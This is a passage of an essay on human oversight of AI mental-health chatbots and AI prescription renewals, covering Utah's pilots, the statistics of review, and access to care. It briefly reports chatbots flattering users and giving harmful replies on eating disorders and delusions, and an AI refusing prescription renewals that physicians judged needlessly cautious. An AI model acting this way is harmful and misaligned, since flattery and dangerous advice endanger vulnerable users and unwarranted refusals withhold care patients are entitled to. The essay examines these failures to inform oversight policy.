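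If each reviewer cost $100,000 over the ten months, the total would be $2.4 million, or just under $7 a conversation. A company might reasonably think this is too much to spend on a free extra between sessions, but that is a decision about money, and Grow could choose to spend it.

The clients' own therapists could also read the conversations. At least 12,500 therapists, more than half of Grow's clinicians, have a client who uses the coach. On average, each would have about 28 conversations to read over the ten months, which would take about 14 minutes a month. Some would have far more to read than others, and the company would have to pay the therapists for their time. But when reading Anna's conversation, her therapist would remember that she had stopped eating with her flatmates, which no central reviewer would know.

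This would also answer much of the objection about attention because, unlike Mackworth's servicemen, these therapists would read for only a few minutes at a time, and about people they know. They might still skim. Nobody has compared the two ways of reviewing, so it isn't certain that treating therapists would catch more.

If serious errors are very rare, Grow might prevent more harm by paying someone to answer alerts at night than by spending $2.4 million on full reading. To choose well, the company needs to know how many crises its safety model misses.

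### Utah's agreement with Legion Health

Utah's agreement with Legion Health reduces clinicians' review of AI prescription renewals in stages. A clinician must check each of the first 250 renewal requests before anything goes to a pharmacy. If the clinicians agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, Legion may let it send renewals directly, and clinicians check the next 1,000 after they are sent. If they then agree more than 99% of the time, they check only a random sample each month. The pilot had not begun by 2 December 2026, when Constantin reported on it.

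Legion Health's AI may renew drugs such as sertraline and buspirone for patients in Utah. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) says the pilot agreement excludes controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring for safe renewal. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

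Signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects stop the renewal and send the case to a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs these pilots, describes this escalation as immediate. But TechRepublic reports that the full agreement allows up to 24 "business hours" for urgent cases to reach a clinician's queue. If a patient mentions suicidal thoughts on Friday evening, her case might not reach the queue until Monday evening, or Wednesday if a business day has eight hours, and she would then have to wait for someone to open it.

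The thresholds count a disagreement over paperwork the same as one over a patient becoming manic. They do look strict, since more than 98% agreement allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, and more than 99% allows at most nine in 1,000. But if clinicians see the AI's recommendation before they form their own view, automation bias could raise agreement without making anyone safer.

Psychiatrists may also object to the purpose. Brent Kious of the University of Utah, cited by PYMNTS, warned that patients could stay on medication longer than they need to. The rate at which the AI and the clinician agree won't reveal this if both assess only whether it is safe to continue.

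### What Doctronic's early results show

The only results so far come from Doctronic's pilot, which covers about 190 drugs, including some for psychiatric conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations.

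Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% test by either count. That doesn't prove its AI was unsafe, since physicians also disagree with each other. According to State of Utah slides on the early data, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. If careful physicians disagree in more than 2% of cases, a company can meet a 98% standard only by using easier cases, more compliant reviewers or a generous definition of agreement. The company's agreement with the state should define in advance whose opinion counts.

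The physicians also thought that 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who wait needlessly, but the physicians would not have checked the tuned system, so the 250-case check should start again.

Later figures raise more concern. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that journalists obtained from the state, covering 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic reports 97% agreement and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state.

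Doctronic's physicians were still checking every prescription renewal in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has since slowed the move to automation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company used to need 250 renewals in total to move on, and now needs 250 in each group of drugs. Fewer than 600 completed renewals would be enough for two groups at most.

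The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" and asked for a halt. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That was a good answer, but it will no longer apply once the first phase ends.

A reviewer can also lack information. Doctronic's AI relies on pharmacy dispensing records and what the patient tells it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full medical record might contain things the patient doesn't volunteer, such as a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. This matters because some antidepressants can trigger mania. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it, because many people in Utah have no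 regular doctor and other services already renew prescriptions without full records. But a physician who checks the AI's work from the same incomplete file will also miss the diagnosis and record agreement with the AI.

### What 250 cases can miss

Suppose an AI makes a seriously harmful renewal once in every 1,000 cases. If *p* is the rate of harm and *n* the number of cases that clinicians check, the chance that at least one harmful case appears among them is:

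chance of seeing the harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one renewal in 1,000 is harmful (*p* = 0.001), the chance of at least one harmful renewal is 22% in 250 cases and 71% in 1,250. A system with this fault therefore has a 29% chance of passing through both of Legion's checking stages without the harm occurring once. If clinicians recognise only half of the harmful renewals they review, the chances of detection fall to 12% and 46%. The state would need about 3,000 cases, and reviewers who missed no harmful renewals, for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

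Even if clinicians saw the fault once, the pilot might continue, since the second stage allows nine disagreements. At 50,000 renewals a year, the fault would harm about 50 people. Monthly sampling would be slow to find it. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and clinicians checked 10% of them, the sample would have less than a 10% chance each month of including a harmful case.

Staged review is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A mistake that occurs once in 50 cases is over 99% likely to turn up in the first 250. Regulators should use staged review to find common errors and look for rare ones elsewhere, for example in hospital admissions and in calls to patients a few weeks after a renewal. Some harm isn't visible at the time of the renewal, however carefully a clinician reads the request.

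Utah has written better rules for an AI that prescribes acne treatments, a less dangerous product than Legion's. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on the pilot, which uses an AI from Nolla Health. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* require two physicians to approve each prescription at first, and the AI must not miss a single case that it is required to refuse or hand over. Unlike Legion's percentages, this second requirement separates dangerous errors from ordinary disagreements. Nolla Health must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, while the published summary of Legion's agreement mentions monthly reports. After such an event, Nolla Health's system goes back to full human review.

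### A specification for a therapy service

Suppose a clinic wants to offer its clients a chatbot between sessions and expects 200 conversations a day. Illinois would forbid this, but many places would allow it. Nobody has tested the following requirements together, and the exact numbers are judgements unless a calculation or source supports them.

1. A named, licensed clinician is responsible for the service, and has paid time and the powers listed below. Utah already requires a physician's name on every prescription in its pilots. Elish's work on people who take the blame for machines they couldn't control suggests that a name without powers mainly protects the company. No study shows that naming someone reduces harm, so this is a judgement about accountability.

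2. The clinic puts the chatbot's permitted scope in writing. It helps adults with depression, anxiety or insomnia to practise skills that their own therapist has chosen. It doesn't plan treatment, advise on medication or take clients with psychosis, mania or a known eating disorder. The evidence for these limits is fairly good, because recent models often follow a therapist's exercises well but plan badly, and they still respond dangerously to some delusions and eating problems. Therabot did help people at risk of eating disorders, so the clinic could widen the scope for clients whose every message staff will read.

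3. A clinician opens any alert of immediate danger within 15 minutes, day or night, and phones the client. Until then the chatbot keeps talking to her and gives her a crisis number. Less urgent concerns reach her own therapist by the end of the next working day. Mo shows that a staffed service can work to a 15-minute limit, but no trial has shown that 15 minutes is fast enough. Small clinics could share a night rota. One that can't arrange any cover should close the chatbot at night, even though some clients will open ChatGPT instead.

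4. Reviewers and the client's therapist can read the full transcript, along with the treatment plan and notes of recent sessions. A summary isn't enough, because it might omit the one fact that matters, as it did with Owen's file. The therapist reads all of a new client's conversations for the first four weeks. That period is a judgement, but Grow's figures suggest that the average workload would be small.

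5. Reviewers read every conversation with a safety alert, those that score badly, and 20 others a day chosen at random. The fourfold figure from Grow supports reading flagged conversations first, and the arithmetic above shows why the clinic can't stop there. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 contains a missed crisis, a random sample of this size has a 45% chance of including one within a month and a 97% chance within six months. An outside clinician rereads some of the conversations that reviewers passed.

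6. Each reviewer reads at most 30 conversations a day, at about ten minutes each, with a break every half-hour. If 20 flagged conversations come in alongside the 20 random ones, the clinic needs two reviewers. The experiments with hurried radiologists and Mackworth's servicemen support limits and breaks, but nobody has established the right limit for therapy transcripts. The clinic should test its own with planted errors.

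7. The named clinician can suspend the chatbot for one client or for everyone, without asking a manager or the vendor. A severe incident suspends it automatically until staff are reading everything again, as in Utah's acne pilot. So does a new version of the underlying model, which may be worse than the old one, as GPT-5.1 was on eating disorders. The clinic keeps enough appointments free to see people who depend on the chatbot when it goes off.

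8. The clinic reports deaths, suicide attempts and other serious harm to its regulator within 24 hours, whether or not it thinks the chatbot was to blame. Every month it publishes the number of conversations, alerts, false alarms and known missed crises, how long clients waited for a person, and how many transcripts people read. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a change like Grow's new thresholds made clients safer. The clinic also contacts clients who suddenly stop using the chatbot, since some harm never appears in a transcript. The 24-hour limit comes from Utah, and the rest is judgement.

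9. Before the first conversation, clients learn that they will be talking to software, who may read what they write, and how quickly someone will respond to an emergency at three in the morning. They can ask for a person at any time and keep their ordinary treatment if they refuse. Legion's patients must likewise opt in. The terms may not waive the clinic's liability. Utah's AI office found a clause in Doctronic's terms that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages that could be as low as $200, and proposed removing both for the pilot.

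Clients may disclose less if they know that people will read their messages. Anna might tell a chatbot about her skipped meals because she thinks no one will judge her, and keep quiet once she knows that her therapist has access. The clinic still has to tell her, because she can't consent to something she doesn't know about. It could reduce the effect by letting her choose whether her own therapist or a reviewer she will never meet reads her routine conversations. The reviewer would involve the therapist only if there were danger. A clinic could test, at fairly little expense, whether clients disclose more when given this choice by offering it to half of them.

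## Whether requiring a human leaves people without care

A clinic that can't pay for reviewers and a night rota may decide not to offer a chatbot at all. Its patients would then have no help between appointments, and people on its waiting list would have no help of any kind. This is the main objection to requiring human oversight, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Many people who want help with their mental health can't get a therapist.
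2. Some AI support helps people in this position.
3. Requiring a human makes that support more expensive or removes it.
4. So the requirement can do more harm than good.

### How many people go without care

SAMHSA (2026), the American agency that runs the national survey on mental health, estimates that 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that about half of them received treatment. Its *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) estimates that 26.9 million went untreated. The report also found that medication was the most common treatment, so some of the people treated may never have seen a therapist.

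Most untreated adults don't report wanting treatment, though. According to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie*, only 21% of them, about 6 million people, felt an unmet need for it in 2024. When SAMHSA asked people with an unmet need in 2025 why they had gone without, 73% said they thought they should cope alone, 61% thought treatment would cost too much, and 45% didn't know how or where to get it. If cost put off 61% of the 6 million, that would be nearly 4 million adults. This figure is rough because it combines two years of the survey, and it leaves out people too ill to recognise that they need help.

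In England, where NHS treatment is free, the obstacle is more often the wait. The NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* counts 417,996 children and young people still waiting for a first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026. Their median wait so far was 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier. That figure overstates the typical wait because children who get a first contact quickly drop off the list. Adults with serious mental illness waited a median of 66 days for their second contact, slightly less than the year before. So a great many people do have trouble getting care, though far fewer than the often-cited 26.9 million.

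### Who turns to chatbots, and why

In a poll by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, 16% of adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Other surveys give very different figures, probably in part because they ask different questions. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports 53.6% in a survey that also counted everyday stress. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 19.2% for Americans aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share had received counselling. Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 3% for adolescents in England. Use also seems to rise with distress. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a study in which almost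 half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to it for help.

Lack of access explains some of this. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. But among people who had used AI for any health question, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer, and 36% that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Only 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

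Some people would rather not talk to a person. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason they gave was that they didn't want to burden other people. They came from a paid survey site, so they may not be typical. However, RAND also found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots. In a survey by BACP, a British association for counsellors and psychotherapists, nearly half of young adults said they turn to AI about their mental health when they could have talked to someone.

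The objection that requiring a human leaves people without care is partly about shortage and partly about preference, and only the shortage would go away if governments paid for more care. More therapists would help an uninsured man who can't afford one, but they wouldn't do much for a woman who already has a therapist and asks ChatGPT at midnight because she feels she has worn out everybody she knows.

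### Whether the software helps them

Therabot did better than a waiting list, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise be waiting. But staff were reading its messages, so the trial is better evidence for supervised software than for the objection that requiring a human leaves people without care.

The evidence on unsupervised chatbots is mostly users' opinions, and opinions don't measure whether anyone got better. In KFF's poll, 85% of people who had used AI for their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with its answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. RAND found that 92% of young users thought the advice at least somewhat helpful, but warned that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. The wider public is more pessimistic. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 36% of adults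 think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran that poll, found that adults under 30 were also pessimistic, although they use chatbots for support more than older people do.

Chatbots may do the most harm to the people in most danger. Benefits were common across Varadarajan and colleagues' sample, but participants who had thought about suicide in the past year described more harmful chatbot behaviour and more reliance on the chatbot than the others did. The premise that AI support helps is therefore plausible for people with mild problems but doubtful for someone like Ruth.

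### What a human requirement costs

Some ways of requiring a human restrict access to care much more than others. Illinois forbids AI from conducting therapy, however closely a therapist supervises it, and this removed a product from the state. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that Ash stopped people there from setting up a profile. The Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke* mentions that other apps seem to have left too. Requiring a clinician to approve each reply would have nearly the same effect.

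Reading conversations afterwards is much cheaper. Staff could read Grow Therapy's coaching conversations for an estimated $7 each. For a client who talked to the coach twice a week, that would come to about $60 a month if staff read everything, or about $6 if they read a tenth. Having someone answer alerts at night would cost extra. A $60 monthly charge would deter many uninsured people, though a $6 charge probably wouldn't.

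Companies also close mental health products for reasons unrelated to a human requirement. Woebot, an older chatbot that followed written scripts, shut down its app in June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) describes how Joe Braidwood closed his product, Yara AI, because he decided it was too dangerous. So only some of the lost services are evidence against requiring human oversight, and patients may be better off without some of them.

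### A therapist, nothing or ChatGPT

Defenders of a ban tend to compare a therapy app with a good therapist, while app makers compare it with no care at all. But many people who can't use the app will open a general-purpose chatbot, which therapy laws often don't cover. Marketplace (2025) quotes Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who said that bans like the one in Illinois don't address people turning to ChatGPT and Character.AI for support. Ash's maker made the same point to the people it turned away, in a message that blamed "misguided legislation" for banning apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm" (Fortune, 2025).

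The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but a simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose 1,000 people in Anna's position would each have sent Ash one message about food. At the rates in *Beyond Simulations*, which apparently comes from Ash's maker, they would have received about 80 harmful replies. The same messages to GPT-5.2 would have produced about 540. Blocking Ash would therefore reduce the number of harmful replies only if at least 852 of the 1,000 gave up chatbots altogether instead of switching to GPT-5.2. If they switched to the safer GPT-5, at least 556 would have to give up chatbots.

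OpenAI has released newer models since, and the calculation leaves out any benefits of either chatbot. But it shows that the most important fact is how many people switch to another chatbot when a company or a legislature takes one away.

### What users do when a chatbot disappears

Nobody seems to have published a study of what people in Illinois did after Ash blocked them. The nearest evidence mainly concerns AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which companies withdrew or changed a chatbot, and analyses Reddit posts from 90 days before to 14 days after 19 of them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. On several measures, the rise was larger when the change cut off more of the relationship or when the company did less to help users through it.

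Only three of the 19 platforms were therapy or mental health chatbots. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more upset than those who just delete the app, and two weeks of posts can't show where everyone went. Do and colleagues also describe a survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion service that closed. These users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought the loss was reversible kept trying to restore the chatbot, while those who thought it was final were more likely to grieve and accept it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of one person who stopped using a chatbot entirely after an update made it colder.

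Some people evidently switch and some stop, but none of these studies gives the proportions. A survey of people in Illinois who used therapy apps before the ban could measure them at little cost, and the state should consider running one.

Withdrawing an AI product can be justified and still be done badly. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) compares a sudden withdrawal to a therapist who disappears without a last session. It recommends notice, a gradual reduction in use where possible, and referral to human services for people at high risk. It also warns that a sudden end may be hardest on people with few alternatives, such as those in rural areas. Woebot gave its users about two months' notice and let them download their conversations, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). A legislature that bans a product could require the company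 to do at least the same.

### Software for the poor

Critics of the objection fear a two-tier service in which people with money see therapists and everyone else gets unsupervised software. Something like this already exists, since uninsured Americans are twice as likely as insured ones to ask AI about their mental health. Banning therapy apps wouldn't end it, because free chatbots would still be available.

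The fear is much more justified when an insurer or health service makes the choice for the patient. Suppose an English clinic gives a chatbot to every child who has waited 328 days and records them as seen. Its waiting-time figures would improve even though none of those children had met a clinician. A fair service would offer the chatbot according to need, supervise it equally well for everyone, and keep each child's place in the queue to see a clinician.

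### Harm that nobody sees

An unsupervised chatbot service has no way of detecting whether a user who stops writing has recovered, lost interest or gone into hospital. RAND found that 63% of young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, and only 42% of the adults in KFF's poll later saw a mental health professional. The favourable surveys may also miss serious harm, since people in hospital are unlikely to answer a poll.

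This is a strong reason for some oversight of the software, but it doesn't mean a therapist must conduct or approve each conversation. A company could be required to contact a random sample of its users a month later, including those who had stopped using the software, and to publish the results. The same standard should apply to the alternatives. Nobody tracks what happens to most people who go without care. Robert Levenson, a psychologist writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that researchers must ask how often terrible events happen with human therapists as well as with bots.

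### The pressure to pay for people

Long waiting lists put pressure on governments to hire more staff, and cheap software might reduce that pressure without providing the care people are waiting for. Montemayor and colleagues had this in mind when they objected to the label "empathic AI". No study seems to have tested whether software has this effect, but it would not be surprising.

However, queues haven't been very effective at producing enough staff. The number of English children waiting for a first contact rose by nearly 59,000 in a year, even though services saw more children than before. If a supervised chatbot would help Anna this month, it would also be hard to justify to her withholding it to put pressure on a health minister, since she never joined that campaign. Health services could keep up the pressure more fairly by publishing how long people wait for a human and never counting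 a chatbot conversation as an appointment.

AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, points out that the governor of Illinois also presented the ban as a way to protect existing jobs. Protecting jobs helps patients only where there are enough therapists to see them.

### Supervision that depends on risk

Several contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report reject a single rule for all AI, but they would set the level of supervision differently. Daniel Barron would base it on the task, with very little for booking appointments or giving standard advice about sleep and a lot for a definitive diagnosis. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped to run the Therabot trial, would base it on the evidence that a system is safe and effective, and thinks no generative AI should yet treat a diagnosed condition without human oversight. The law professor Hank Greely puts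 the burden of proof on the people promoting the AI. If they could show that patients do at least as well without a human in the loop, he wouldn't require one for the AI's direct use.

Jacobson's and Barron's tests work best together. A sleep programme that has done well in trials might need only sampled review, but even an impressive system shouldn't decide alone whether Ruth goes home. A task can also look safer than it is. "Help me eat healthier" is a low-risk request when Martin makes it but a dangerous one when Anna does, and software that sorts requests by subject would treat them alike. Supervision therefore has to be able to increase during a conversation.

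### Therapy over the counter

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report compares a language model used for therapy without a clinician to an over-the-counter painkiller, which regulators have decided people can use safely by themselves. It suggests that regulators would treat such a model similarly, for example by checking whether its claims are valid. It notes that some chatbots are effectively available this way already, without approval or rigorous testing.

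When a drug company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter in the United States, the FDA usually expects evidence that ordinary buyers understand the label, can tell whether the drug is right for them, and use it properly at home. A chatbot for mild insomnia could face similar tests:

- People with mania, whose sleeplessness needs different treatment, would have to recognise that the product wasn't for them, or the product would have to turn them away.
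- A trial would have to show that users slept better without staff reading their messages, with a check on everyone's health some weeks later.
- The label would have to explain when to stop and see a doctor, and enough users would have to do it.

This model would fail Anna, who would tick the box saying she had no eating disorder because she is hiding it and may not think she has one. Over-the-counter approval suits problems that people can recognise in themselves and that rarely hide something worse. These probably include mild insomnia and fear of public speaking, but not dieting or severe depression.

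Cost is the other difficulty. Woebot's founder found the FDA's requirements too expensive, even though the chatbot didn't need a prescription. A company that pays for trials has to compete with free chatbots whose makers avoid medical claims and run no trials. Few companies will take the over-the-counter route unless approval brings some reward, such as payment by insurers, or regulators start to judge chatbots by what people use them for as well as by how companies describe them.

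### Asking for a human, or declining one

Patients could instead have the right to choose whether a human is involved. BACP supports informed consent and "appropriate opt-outs" in its response to a September 2026 report by Britain's commission on AI in healthcare. A right to a human is easy to defend for decisions that can take away someone's liberty, because the patient needs reasons from somebody who can change the outcome. Patients shouldn't have to ask for a human in these cases, since a person in crisis may not know that they can.

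In ordinary therapy, a right to a human therapist is useful only if there are enough therapists. A clinic can tell a patient that she is free to refuse the chatbot and then offer her an appointment in eleven months. The right therefore needs a time limit and a rule that patients who refuse the software don't lose their place on the waiting list.

The right to decline a human gets less attention, although it may matter more to people who feel they are a burden. It seems fairly acceptable for an adult with a mild problem to decline a human therapist, just as she may buy a self-help book instead, but declining all supervision is harder to accept. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the more severe people's problems were, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate in a crisis. If a service let everyone switch off escalation, many of the people most likely to need it would go without it.

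Forcing human oversight on patients who don't want it has a drawback, because they can go to a chatbot that has no clinician behind it. A reasonable compromise would let patients stop their own therapist from routinely reading what they write, while the service could still contact them if their lives seem to be in danger. Some people will leave when they learn of this exception, and the service should count how many.
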